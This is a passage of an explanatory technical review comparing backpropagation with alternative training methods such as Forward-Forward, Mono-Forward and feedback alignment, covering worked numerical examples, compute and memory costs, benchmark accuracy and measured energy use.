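# Alternatives to backpropagation and analogue hardware for cheap neural network training

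## How backpropagation trains a network, and what it costs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training a network means searching for weights that make its outputs useful. Developers train almost every modern network with backpropagation, which computes how each weight affects the error, working layer by layer back from the output. They run it on digital chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many multiplications at once.

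For decades researchers have also looked for ways to train networks without backpropagation, some because they doubt that the brain could use it, and others because they want to train on analogue hardware. Such hardware represents numbers by continuous physical quantities, such as voltage or light intensity, and might need far less energy. Training this way would also matter for regulation, because some AI laws apply only to models whose training took a very large amount of computation. Researchers judge all of these methods against backpropagation.

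### One training step, with numbers

An example network has two inputs, two hidden units (A and B) and one output unit. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by the weight on its connection and adds up the products. If the sum is positive, the unit outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero (this rule is called a ReLU). A unit's output for a given input is called its activation. The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way, but doesn't apply the ReLU.

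Let the inputs be 1 and 2, and let the correct answer be 2. The forward pass computes the network's output from these inputs. Unit A has weights 0.5 and 0.25, so its activation is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. Unit B has weights −0.5 and 0.5, so its activation is 0.5. The output weights are 0.6 and 0.8, so the network's answer is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong that answer is. Using half the squared difference, the loss is 0.5 × (2 − 1)² = 0.5.

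To improve the network, the training program needs the gradient, which lists how the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. A slow way to find it is to nudge one weight, rerun the network, record the new loss, and repeat this for every other weight. This takes six reruns here and billions for a large language model. Backpropagation finds the whole gradient in one backward pass, which sends error information from the output back to the weights.

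With this loss, the sensitivity to the output is the output minus the target, which is −1. The weight from A to the output multiplied an activation of 1, so its gradient is −1 × 1 = −1. B's activation was 0.5, so the gradient for its weight is −0.5. The error is then passed back to the hidden layer through the same weights. A's weight is 0.6, so its share of the error is −1 × 0.6 = −0.6, and B's is −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. Both units had positive sums, so the ReLU passes these values on unchanged, whereas it would have blocked the value for a unit with a negative sum. Multiplying each share by each of the two inputs gives the last four gradients. In this example, the update then subtracts a tenth of each gradient from its weight.

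| Connection | Weight before | Gradient | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 to A | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.56 |
| input 2 to A | 0.25 | −1.20 | 0.37 |
| input 1 to B | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.42 |
| input 2 to B | 0.50 | −1.60 | 0.66 |
| A to output | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0.70 |
| B to output | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.85 |

On the same input, the network now outputs 1.675, and the loss has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.05. Real training averages gradients over a batch of many examples and repeats the step thousands of times. Backpropagation and every method that competes with it are ways of solving the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which weights to change, and in which direction, given the result at the output.

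### Counting the operations

In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit for the amount of computation in a training run). The backward pass costs about 4 per weight: 2 for the weight's own gradient and 2 to hand the error down to the layer below. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the same figures for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and so the cost of training one is roughly

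FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where "parameters" means the weights plus a few other adjustable numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this approximation to relate a model's loss to its training computation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for a database of notable models, still relies on it where developers publish no figure. The 2:1 ratio between the passes is not exact. When Epoch AI worked through small networks operation by operation, the first layer came out at 1:1, since nothing lies below it that needs an error signal. Deep networks with large batches came out close to 2:1.

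For example, the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. Training it on 10 billion tokens, or about 40 GB of text (Thomas, 2025, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*), would take 6 × 124 million × 10 billion, or about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

That number depends on which parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, while DeepMind's later "Chinchilla" study counted every parameter. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. For this model, the two methods give about 85 million and 124 million parameters. The larger count gives the better estimate, because GPT-2 uses the same table again as its last layer, where it does require multiplications. The rule also ignores attention, the step that compares tokens with one another,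 which would add roughly 15 percent here at GPT-2's context length of 1,024 tokens.

Converting FLOP into GPU hours requires assuming a speed. Chips never reach their advertised peak in training, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 percent. For the A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, EleutherAI's rule of thumb is 120 trillion FLOP per second in practice. At that rate the job takes 62,000 seconds, or about 17 GPU hours. This estimate is a little pessimistic. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that did the same job in 90 minutes on eight A100s, or 12 GPU hours, with each GPU achieving about 170 trillion FLOP per second.

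Newer chips are faster. A larger training run for nanochat, a later Karpathy project, took 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP and finished in 10,949 seconds, according to documentation on Mintlify. Willison (2026) reports that a run of that length used eight H100s, the generation after the A100, so each chip performed about 490 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, the 124-million-parameter job would need a little over 4 GPU hours.

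The backpropagation baseline that a rival method must beat also keeps getting faster. *NanoGPT speedrunning* is an open contest to train a model of this size to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the record from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 2 minutes 20 seconds, and a post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) puts it at 77 seconds by June 2026. The gains that the speedrun write-up lists came from better architecture, data handling, update rules and code, rather than from changes to backpropagation itself. A rival method ten times faster than backpropagation was in early 2024 would now be slower than backpropagation, though some of the same improvements might help the rival too.

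### Memory, and how to trade it for time

The backward pass in the small example reused the inputs and the activations 1 and 0.5. A GPU therefore has to store each layer's activations from when it computes them until the backward pass reaches that layer.

How much room do they take? By the accounting in Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, weights, gradients and the running averages that the usual update rule (Adam) keeps for each weight come to 16 bytes per parameter, or 2 GB for the 124-million model. That part stays fixed. Activations grow with the amount of text in the batch. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, give the bytes per transformer layer as

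s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h)

where s is the length of each text in tokens, b the number of texts processed together, h the width of the layer and a its number of attention heads (parallel copies of the comparison between tokens). The small GPT-2 has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 12 heads. One text of 1,024 tokens then takes about 90 MB per layer and 1.1 GB altogether. Sixty-four such texts take 69 GB, most of the memory of an 80 GB A100.

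Checkpointing reduces the memory needed for activations by storing only a few and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, divide a network of n layers into k segments and store only each segment's output. Memory must then hold the k stored outputs plus the activations of the n/k layers in the segment being recomputed, a total that is smallest when k is about the square root of n. On a 1,000-layer image network, this method cut memory from 48 GB to 7 GB.

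Recomputing all the activations takes one extra forward pass, which adds 2 FLOP to the original 6, or a third more computation. That agrees with the 30 to 40 percent of extra time that Korthikanti and colleagues measured. The second term in their formula comes from attention, whose activations take up a lot of memory but are quick to recompute, and in the GPT-2 example it makes up 70 percent of the total. By recomputing only those activations and spreading more of the rest across GPUs, they cut activation memory fivefold and removed over 90 percent of the extra time. Developers can also split a batch into pieces, run them in turn and add up the gradients, so that memory only has to hold the activations of one piece at a time.

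This limits how much a training method gains just by not storing activations. On a large cluster, memory typically does not limit pretraining once checkpointing is on, according to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* in How To Scale Your Model. Someone with a single GPU has more to gain, but activations take up only part of the memory needed. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB before it processes any tokens, and a new method that keeps Adam's running averages still has to store them.

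### What backpropagation requires

Besides stored activations, backpropagation requires feedback through the same weights used in the forward pass, layers to be processed in sequence, and exact knowledge of the forward computation. The burden of each requirement varies greatly with the hardware.

Storing a network's intermediate values takes a lot of memory on a GPU, as the figures above show, and is awkward on analogue hardware, where the values are transient voltages or light waves. *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, a review by Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), describes two hardware experiments that had to use external memory to hold the network's states between two phases of training. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Hinton sees no convincing evidence that the cortex stores neural activities for a later backward pass.

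In the worked example, the output weights 0.6 and 0.8 were used both to carry activations forward and to carry the error back. Neuroscientists call this need for the same weights in both directions the weight transport problem. It causes little trouble on a GPU, where both passes read the weights from memory, although *Learning Without Feedback* points out that it restricts how hardware can access its memory. Some analogue devices can run signals backwards through the same physical weights, while others would need a second, matching set. A brain would also need a second set, since a synapse carries signals one way. Two-way connections between neurons are more common in the cortex than chance would predict, but *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* notes that they are not always present. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error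 backpropagation for deep learning*, set out to show that the two sets need not match exactly.

Layers have to wait for one another during training, which *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (2016) calls locking. A layer cannot compute until the layers before it have finished, and it cannot update until the error has come back through all the layers after it. On one GPU this wastes little capacity, because each layer can use the whole chip in its turn. When developers spread the layers over many GPUs, some GPUs sit idle at the start and end of every batch. Engineers reduce this idle time by feeding in several small batches in succession, but this requires storing more activations. In analogue hardware with a separate physical block for each layer, the blocks would idle in the same way. Hinton objects that the brain has to handle a continuous stream of sensation and cannot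 keep stopping to send errors back.

Digital and analogue hardware differ most in how exactly their computations can be known. Sending the error back through a ReLU requires knowing that it is a ReLU and which side of zero the sum fell on. On a GPU this information is already available, since the forward pass is itself a program and software can derive the backward pass from it. An analogue device has manufacturing flaws, noise and drift that no description fully captures. Hinton points out that inserting a black box into the forward pass makes backpropagation impossible unless one first learns a differentiable model of the box. Momeni and colleagues describe a compromise in which the hardware runs the forward pass and an imperfect digital model supplies the backward one. An imperfect model can be enough in practice because the gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction, but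 building the model still gets harder as the device grows.

The case against backpropagation is fairly weak on GPUs, where storage and waiting are the only major drawbacks and engineers have reduced both. It is stronger for analogue machines. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) questions whether backpropagation suits optical and analogue networks, but acknowledges that none of the alternatives has matched it, even in simulation. Momeni and colleagues cite layer-by-layer methods that equalled its accuracy on tasks with up to 100 classes, but none that has reached the same scale as backpropagation. Hinton, who proposes Forward-Forward as a replacement, expects very large models to keep using backpropagation.

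### The usual tests, and two kinds of training

Claims about alternatives mostly rest on a handful of tests. One of the easy ones is MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Hinton estimates that a plain network trained with backpropagation gets about 1.4 percent of the test images wrong when it has no information about which pixels are neighbours, and that a convolutional network, which uses the layout, gets about 0.6 percent wrong. In the plain setting, Hinton takes an error above 2 percent as a sign that a new method works much less well than backpropagation, or that its inventors failed to tune it.

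CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has the same number in a hundred classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes. Methods that do well on MNIST often perform poorly on ImageNet.

Language models are measured by next-token loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. The speedrun's target of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 4 percent for the right token. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of computation, so a method whose final loss is 5 percent higher has in effect wasted more than half of its computation.

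Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a huge body of general text. It accounts for nearly all the computation in the examples above. Fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained model for a particular task or style of answering, using much less data. Much of what the network needs is already in its weights, so small changes can be enough. A method that fine-tunes a large model well may therefore still be useless for pretraining one. If backpropagation produced the starting weights, the computation it used should be included in the total for the fine-tuned model.

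## Forward-Forward and other layer-by-layer training

In local learning, each layer updates its weights using only information available at that layer. No error signal is sent back from the output, so most of backpropagation's requirements no longer apply. The hard part is choosing a goal for a middle layer without a signal about how its output affects the final answer.

The Forward-Forward algorithm, which Hinton proposed in 2022, trains every layer to tell real data from false data. Researchers have since replaced most of its parts and made it far more accurate on images, but they have kept the rule that no error signal passes between layers. That rule reduces accuracy somewhat and saves less computation than one might expect.

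### One layer, with numbers

Forward-Forward replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The positive pass runs real examples through the network, and the negative pass runs false ones. In both passes each layer computes its goodness, usually the sum of its squared activations. Training pushes goodness above a threshold for positive data and below it for negative data. The probability that a layer gives to its input being real is

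p = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − G))

where G is the goodness and θ the threshold. When the two are equal, p is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as goodness grows.

For example, suppose a layer with two units receives the input (0.6, 0.8). Unit A has weights 1 and 0.5, so its activation is 1. Unit B has weights 0 and 2.5, so its activation is 2. The goodness is 1² + 2² = 5. With a threshold of 2, p is 0.953, so the layer classifies this input as almost certainly real.

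The training program then changes each weight by

2 × ε × d × (activation of the unit) × (input on that connection)

where ε is the learning rate and d measures how the log-probability of the right answer changes as goodness rises. For a positive example d is 1 − p, and for a negative example it is −p. The table gives the result of one update with a learning rate of 0.1.

| | If the input was real | If the input was false |
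|---|---|---|
| d | 0.047 | −0.953 |
| Activations after the update | 1.01 and 2.02 | 0.81 and 1.62 |
| Goodness after the update | 5.10 | 3.28 |
| p after the update | 0.957 | 0.78 |

If the input was real, the layer's weights barely change because it was already right, whereas the correction for a false input is twenty times larger. The formula uses only information available at the layer itself. The update is still a gradient, but only of the layer's own goodness. Hinton chose a sum of squares as the measure of goodness partly because its derivative is simple.

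Before passing its activations on, the layer divides them by their length, the square root of the goodness. This normalisation preserves only their relative sizes. Here (1, 2) becomes (0.447, 0.894). Without this step, the next layer could separate real from false data by the length of its input vector alone, without learning any new features.

In the example, the update scaled both activations by the same factor, so the normalised output did not change. Hinton shows that this holds for any fully connected layer. All the layers can therefore update at once on an input without changing what the layers above them receive.

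### Labels and testing

A layer that only separates real images from false ones cannot classify digits, so Hinton writes the label into the image. MNIST images have a black border, so the first ten pixels can hold the label, with one pixel switched on to mark the digit. A positive example is a digit with its correct label, and a negative example is the same digit with a wrong label. The two differ only in the label, so image features unrelated to the label don't help tell them apart.

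To classify a new digit, the program runs the network ten times, once with each label in place. It adds up the goodness of every hidden layer except the first and picks the label with the highest total. The number of passes grows with the number of classes, so ImageNet would need a thousand for each photograph. A faster but less accurate method is to run the network once with a neutral label, 0.1 in each of the ten label pixels, and feed the hidden activations to a separate classifier. Hinton also used the neutral pass during training to find wrong labels that were hard to reject. Training on negative examples with these labels cut the number of epochs (passes through the training set) to about a third.

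Forward-Forward can also learn without labels. In one experiment, Hinton spliced pairs of digits together with blotchy masks to make negative images with realistic strokes but no coherent overall shape. A simple classifier on top of the trained hidden layers misclassified 1.37 percent of MNIST test images. Hinton called the hand-made negatives a temporary crutch, since a general method would need another source of negative data.

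### Hinton's results

With the labels included in the images, a network with four hidden layers of 2,000 units had an error of 1.36 percent on MNIST after 60 epochs. Backpropagation takes about 20 epochs to do as well. Doubling the learning rate and stopping after 40 epochs gave 1.46 percent. When Hinton added copies of the training images shifted by up to two pixels and trained for 500 epochs, the error fell to 0.64 percent, about the same as for a convolutional network trained with backpropagation.

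Hinton also tested Forward-Forward on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, using networks with two or three hidden layers in which each unit received input from an 11-by-11 patch of the layer below. Backpropagation got 37 percent of the test images wrong with two layers and 39 percent with three. Forward-Forward got 41 to 46 percent wrong, depending on the goodness measure and the way of testing. Its best result was 41 percent at both depths, so the gap with backpropagation didn't grow, although one extra layer is a small test of depth. The difference was larger on the training images, where backpropagation got 0 to 2 percent wrong and Forward-Forward got 20 to 33 percent wrong.

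Hinton found Forward-Forward somewhat slower than backpropagation and slightly worse at generalising on several of the toy problems, so he thought it unlikely to replace backpropagation where power is not an issue. He suggested it might be useful as a model of how the cortex learns and as a way of training very low-power analogue hardware. The method still works with a black box between two layers, because no error has to travel back through it. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) adapts the method to units that output only 0 or 1, and is intended for low-power circuits.

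The 2022 paper also describes weaknesses that most later work tries to fix. What a later layer learns cannot influence an earlier one. To address this, Hinton treated the image as a video with identical frames and let activity flow down as well as up over several time steps, which gave 1.31 percent error on MNIST. Each example also gives a layer very little information, because whether it is real or false is only one bit. Hinton suggested dividing a layer into many small blocks that each make this decision separately.

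### What the repairs put back

Both weaknesses were worse in convolutional networks. Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025), in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, trained one with plain Forward-Forward on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell from layer to layer. Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, estimated how much information a layer's goodness gives about an image's class. Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes 3.3 bits. A single goodness value supplied about 0.24 bits per layer, while separate values for different regions of the image supplied at least 1.1 to 2.5 bits.

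The main repairs give each layer more to learn from:

- **Channel-wise competition.** A convolutional layer produces many maps of features, called channels. Papachristodoulou and colleagues, in 2024, divided the channels into one group per class and trained each layer to give the correct group the highest goodness. The label now enters through the loss instead of the pixels, so training needs no negative pass and testing needs only one pass. The drawback is that the number of channels must grow with the number of classes, which Gong and colleagues consider impractical for ImageNet.
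- **Self-contrastive data.** This method builds both positive and negative examples from unlabelled images, and a linear classifier learns the labels at the end. It restores learning without labels and does away with Hinton's hand-made masks.
- **Spatial goodness.** Gong and colleagues cut each channel into patches and take the mean squared activation of each patch. A fixed random matrix turns this long list of values into one score per class, and the layer trains on the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The number of channels no longer depends on the number of classes. Their largest network classified 51.58 percent of ImageNet test images correctly, which they describe as the first successful use of Forward-Forward on ImageNet.
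- **Mono-Forward.** In this method, which Spyra (2025), in *Beyond Backpropagation*, describes and tests, a learned matrix multiplies a layer's activations to give one score per class. The local loss changes both the matrix and the layer's weights, and its gradient stops there. Each layer learns directly from the label in a single pass.

In Mono-Forward, each layer has its own small classifier, though the literature still calls the class scores goodness. This is close to methods that predate Forward-Forward. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) compares Mono-Forward to a local-error method that Nøkland and Eidnes published in 2019, and credits another layer-by-layer method from that year with 58.1 percent on ImageNet. The paper's own variant compares each layer's output with learned reference vectors for every class. This made it more than 40 times faster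 than the original Forward-Forward algorithm, but it reached only 25.7 percent on ImageNet, against 71.59 percent for backpropagation.

Chen interprets the repairs as partial substitutes for what the backward pass supplies. In this view, writing the label into the input replaces the label information that backpropagation brings to every layer, longer lists of goodness values substitute for its richer error signal, and combining the outputs of several layers at the end restores some of the lost coordination between them. Chen has not tested these substitutes one at a time, but the interpretation fits the history, in which accuracy rose as each layer received more information about the label.

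Some reported improvements start from a weak baseline. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward–Forward Learning* (Beigzad and Verma, 2026) raises MNIST accuracy from 92 to 94.45 percent, and *NetworkFF* (Beigzad, 2025) raises it from 92 to 93.8 percent. Hinton's network had already reached 98.64 percent in 2022. Both improved versions still have test errors well above Hinton's 2 percent limit.

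### A matched comparison with backpropagation

Chen's June 2026 paper is the most careful test of the repaired method. Chen built a strong version of Forward-Forward, called DTG-FF, then trained the same network with backpropagation under the same conditions, whereas comparisons with backpropagation often use different networks or training schedules.

DTG-FF uses spatial goodness and a fixed random matrix in each layer, as Gong and colleagues do. It adds an adjustable scale for each layer's goodness and a final classifier that takes input from several layers at once without sending gradients into them. The matched backpropagation network has the same seven convolutional layers and is trained with the same image augmentation for the same 400 epochs. It also has a classifier at every layer, but its gradients can pass between layers.

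The table gives test accuracy in percent. Only the last two rows come from matched training. Chen takes the others from the original papers, which used different networks and training schedules.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Forward-Forward | about 59 | – |
| Channel-wise competition | 78.11 | 51.23 |
| Self-contrastive data | 80.75 | – |
| Spatial goodness | 90.62 | 65.42 |
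| DTG-FF | 91.33 | 67.28 |
| Matched backpropagation | 93.73 | 73.21 |

Backpropagation scores 2.40 points higher than DTG-FF on CIFAR-10 and 5.93 points higher on CIFAR-100. A second pair of runs from different random weights gave gaps of 2.45 and 5.85 points. To check whether DTG-FF's separate update rules for each layer could explain the gap, Chen gave the backpropagation network the same arrangement, which changed its CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.01 points. A more ordinary backpropagation network, with a single classifier at the end, did better still, at 94.80 percent.

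Chen reports the best test accuracy seen during training, which overstates both methods' accuracy. The comparison also doesn't prove that blocking the gradients between layers causes the whole gap, because the two networks also differ in their local losses and in whether their layer classifiers learn. An experiment that changed only the blocking would settle this, but Chen leaves it to future work.

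On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and larger images, DTG-FF reached 49.4 percent. Chen compares this with 75.6 percent for a network that other researchers trained with backpropagation but without labels, and describes a ceiling on real data. That claim is too strong, because the two networks have different designs and Chen's list of newer work includes a Forward-Forward variant by Jiang and colleagues that reached 73.01 percent on ImageNet-100. The low result is probably due more to DTG-FF than to layer-by-layer training in general.

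The gap with backpropagation is still closing on small images. The same list has other results that appeared after Chen submitted the paper. Jiang and colleagues reached 70.80 percent on CIFAR-100. HCL-FF, a method by Yao and colleagues, reached 91.68 percent on CIFAR-10 and 70.09 percent on CIFAR-100, and a third new method, by Ghader and colleagues, reached 89.37 percent on CIFAR-10 and 63.52 percent on CIFAR-100. The best of these CIFAR-100 results is 2.4 points below Chen's matched backpropagation network, though the training conditions may differ.

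#### Synthetic tests that point the wrong way

Chen also shows that artificial data can make Forward-Forward look better than it is. In these tests, a random network assigns classes to random inputs, and other networks learn to reproduce its answers. DTG-FF was 0.23 points behind matched backpropagation with five classes but 2 points ahead with fifty. From these results alone, one might expect layer-by-layer training to gain on backpropagation as problems get larger.

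On photographs, by contrast, the gap widens with the number of classes. Chen's explanation is that adding classes to the artificial task mostly adds outputs, whereas adding classes of photographs also requires finer distinctions, such as between similar animals. To test this, Chen used two sets of labels for the same CIFAR-100 images, one with 20 broad classes and one with 100 narrow ones. After 50 epochs, backpropagation led by 7.99 points on the broad classes and by 11.35 on the narrow ones. This supports the explanation only weakly, because both methods were still improving and the gap on the narrow classes later shrank to 5.93.

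#### Memory on a small GPU

Forward-Forward's most practical potential benefit is lower memory use. A layer can update its weights and discard its working values before the next layer starts, so the memory for activations need not grow with depth. Chen tested this on a laptop GPU with 8 GB of memory, using 224-by-224-pixel images and batches of 128.

| Method | Peak memory (GB) | Images per second |
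|---|---|---|
| Plain backpropagation | 8.18 | 14 |
| Backpropagation, batch split in two | 4.18 | 157 |
| Backpropagation, batch split in four | 2.19 | 157 |
| Backpropagation with checkpointing | 6.35 | 92 |
| DTG-FF | 7.90 | 138 |

With the batch split, an option that any standard training program offers, backpropagation used about half the memory of DTG-FF and ran 14 percent faster. Without the split, backpropagation ran out of GPU memory and seems to have spilled into the computer's slower main memory, and DTG-FF beat it easily.

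The comparison is a little unfair to DTG-FF, which could split its batches too, but it shows that backpropagation fits on a cheap GPU without local learning. With small images and equal batches that fitted in memory, DTG-FF used 3 percent less memory than backpropagation and ran 9 percent faster on one network, but on a deeper network with narrower early layers it took 2.6 times as long per step. Chen leaves open whether the saving would matter more in much deeper networks or across several devices.

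### Language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classification. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers have validated Forward-Forward only on small classifiers. Hinton also tried it on text, in a toy experiment where a network learned to predict each character from the previous ten, using 248 strings of 100 characters from Aesop's fables. The positive data were real strings, and the negative data were strings that ended in the network's own prediction. The network predicted better with trained hidden layers than with fixed random ones, but Hinton gives no backpropagation result for comparison.

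Other kinds of local learning have come closer to real language models. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies networks divided into blocks of several layers, each with its own loss. It names a 2021 study as the most direct precedent and says most other work on such blocks has been on image classification. It also discusses two recent attempts on language models. One, LoPT, applies local learning only after pretraining. It cannot start from random weights, because each block's target would then be random too. The other changes the model so that its results can't be compared with ordinary next-token loss.

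According to the same paper, Allen-Zhu and Li proved in 2020 that layer-by-layer training cannot match joint training for certain restricted classes of functions. In those cases, the early layers make errors that only joint training with later layers can correct. The proof doesn't cover practical language models, but it shows that local training itself, and not just a poor choice of goodness, can cause a gap.

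Vocabulary size is another obstacle. A local classifier needs one output for every class, which takes little computation with ten image classes, but GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens. In the smallest GPT-2, whose layers are 768 wide, one such classifier would have about 39 million weights, compared with about 7 million in the transformer layer beneath it. Training a separate classifier at each of the 12 layers would take roughly 6 × 39 million × 12, or 2.8 billion, FLOP per token, compared with about 0.74 billion for backpropagation through the whole model. Dividing the model into two or three blocks would avoid most of this computation, but each block would then need backpropagation inside it.

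### Counting the operations

Local methods save only 2 of backpropagation's 6 FLOP per weight. The backward pass takes 4 FLOP, but 2 of those compute the weight's gradient, which local methods also compute.

| Method | Forward | Weight gradients | Error to the layer below | Total per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Single pass with local losses | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
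| Original Forward-Forward | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

This count was calculated, not measured, and it leaves out the local classifiers and normalisation. By this count, the original Forward-Forward needs a third more computation per training example than backpropagation, because it runs and updates the network twice. Mono-Forward and other single-pass methods need a third less when all the layers train together.

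The number of epochs matters at least as much as the computation per step. Hinton's Forward-Forward network needed 60 epochs on MNIST at 8 FLOP per weight, while backpropagation needs about 20 epochs at 6 FLOP per weight, so Forward-Forward took about four times as much computation to reach the same accuracy. Even for single-pass methods, a small loss of quality could cancel the saving. According to the scaling-law fit by Kaplan and colleagues, a local method that used a third less computation per step but left a language model's loss 2 percent higher would gain nothing.

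### Measured energy

Spyra measured the resources that Forward-Forward, Mono-Forward and Cascaded-Forward use on an A100 GPU. For each method, Spyra trained an identical network with backpropagation, tuned both, and stopped training when accuracy on validation images no longer improved. Cascaded-Forward, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, attaches a classifier to each block of a convolutional network. The blocks either keep their random starting weights or learn from an error signal sent through fixed random connections.

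The table shows average results from three runs. Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey images of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

| Method and task | Accuracy (%) | Backpropagation accuracy (%) | Energy (Wh) | Backpropagation energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward, MNIST | 98.42 | 98.43 | 14.26 | 4.23 |
| Forward-Forward, Fashion-MNIST | 89.63 | 88.88 | 14.28 | 1.48 |
| Cascaded-Forward, random blocks, CIFAR-10 | 66.09 | 79.32 | 5.50 | 6.81 |
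| Cascaded-Forward, trained blocks, CIFAR-10 | 77.60 | 79.32 | 27.37 | 6.81 |
| Mono-Forward, CIFAR-10 | 62.34 | 61.13 | 3.17 | 5.35 |
| Mono-Forward, CIFAR-100 | 30.31 | 29.94 | 2.02 | 2.30 |

Forward-Forward matched backpropagation's accuracy but used between three and ten times as much energy. On the MNIST network in the table, it trained for 87 epochs, compared with 49 for backpropagation, and used 8 FLOP per weight instead of 6. Together these differences account for a factor of about 2.4, but the measured factor was 3.4. Spyra attributes part of the inefficiency to many small operations in succession, which leave the GPU idle. Forward-Forward also used about 2 percent more memory on this network.

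Cascaded-Forward saved energy on CIFAR-10 only when its blocks were left random and untrained, and then it lost 13 points of accuracy. Training the blocks recovered most of that accuracy but took four times as much energy as backpropagation.

Mono-Forward did much better. On CIFAR-10 it used 41 percent less energy than backpropagation, finished 34 percent sooner and was 1.2 points more accurate. It used 12 percent less energy on CIFAR-100 and 13 percent less on MNIST, but 10 percent more on Fashion-MNIST. It saved at most about 5 percent of memory, partly because each layer's classifier and its update rule also need memory.

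Spyra credits the savings to skipping the backward pass, and lists a third as many operations for the local methods. Those counts compare a single forward pass with a complete backpropagation update, so they leave out the local methods' weight gradients. The number of epochs also made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, Mono-Forward trained its three layers one after another for a total of 38 epochs, about 13 per layer, while backpropagation trained all of them for about 51. By these counts, Mono-Forward needed at most a third of the operations, yet it used 59 percent of the energy. The GPU was mostly idle, at 9 to 11 percent utilisation for Mono-Forward and 16 to 17 percent for backpropagation. Measurements on such small networks are a poor guide to large training runs, which keep the chip busy.

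Mono-Forward's lead in accuracy is also uncertain. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* lists it at 56.4 percent on CIFAR-10 with fully connected layers, against 62.5 percent for backpropagation. With convolutional layers, the figures are 82.4 and 84.4 percent. Fully connected networks are a poor choice for photographs anyway. In Spyra's experiments, a convolutional network trained with backpropagation reached 79 percent on CIFAR-10 using 6.81 Wh, about twice the energy that Mono-Forward used to reach 62 percent.

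## Training with random or simplified error signals

Forward-Forward and its relatives send no error signal between layers. A less drastic option keeps the output error but sends it back more simply than backpropagation does. Feedback alignment sends it through fixed random weights, error diffusion gives each hidden unit the error of a single output, and predictive coding lets the error spread while the network's activations settle. All these methods work on small images. On deep networks, the versions that come close to backpropagation either reproduce part of it or need far more computation.

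### Random feedback, with numbers

In the worked example, backpropagation sent the output error of −1 back through the output weights, which were 0.6 for unit A and 0.8 for unit B. Feedback alignment, which Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2016, sends the error back through fixed random numbers instead.

If these are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, A's share of the error is −0.5 and B's is +0.5. B's share has the wrong sign, so the update lowers B's activation, although raising it would improve the answer. The output weights update exactly as in backpropagation, because their gradients need no feedback. The table shows three updates with the same learning rate as before, 0.1.

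| Updates | A to output | B to output | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.55 | 0.10 |

Random feedback learns more slowly here than backpropagation, which reduced the loss to 0.05 in one update. The feedback raises A's activation and lowers B's. Each output weight grows in proportion to its unit's activation, so A's weight grows faster and overtakes B's. The output weights drift towards the pattern of the feedback weights, where A's is also larger, and the feedback comes to resemble what backpropagation would have sent. Researchers call this alignment. The alignment doesn't have to be close, since a small enough update lowers the loss whenever it points within 90 degrees of backpropagation's direction. However, random feedback can be wasteful, and after the third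 update B has switched off for this input.

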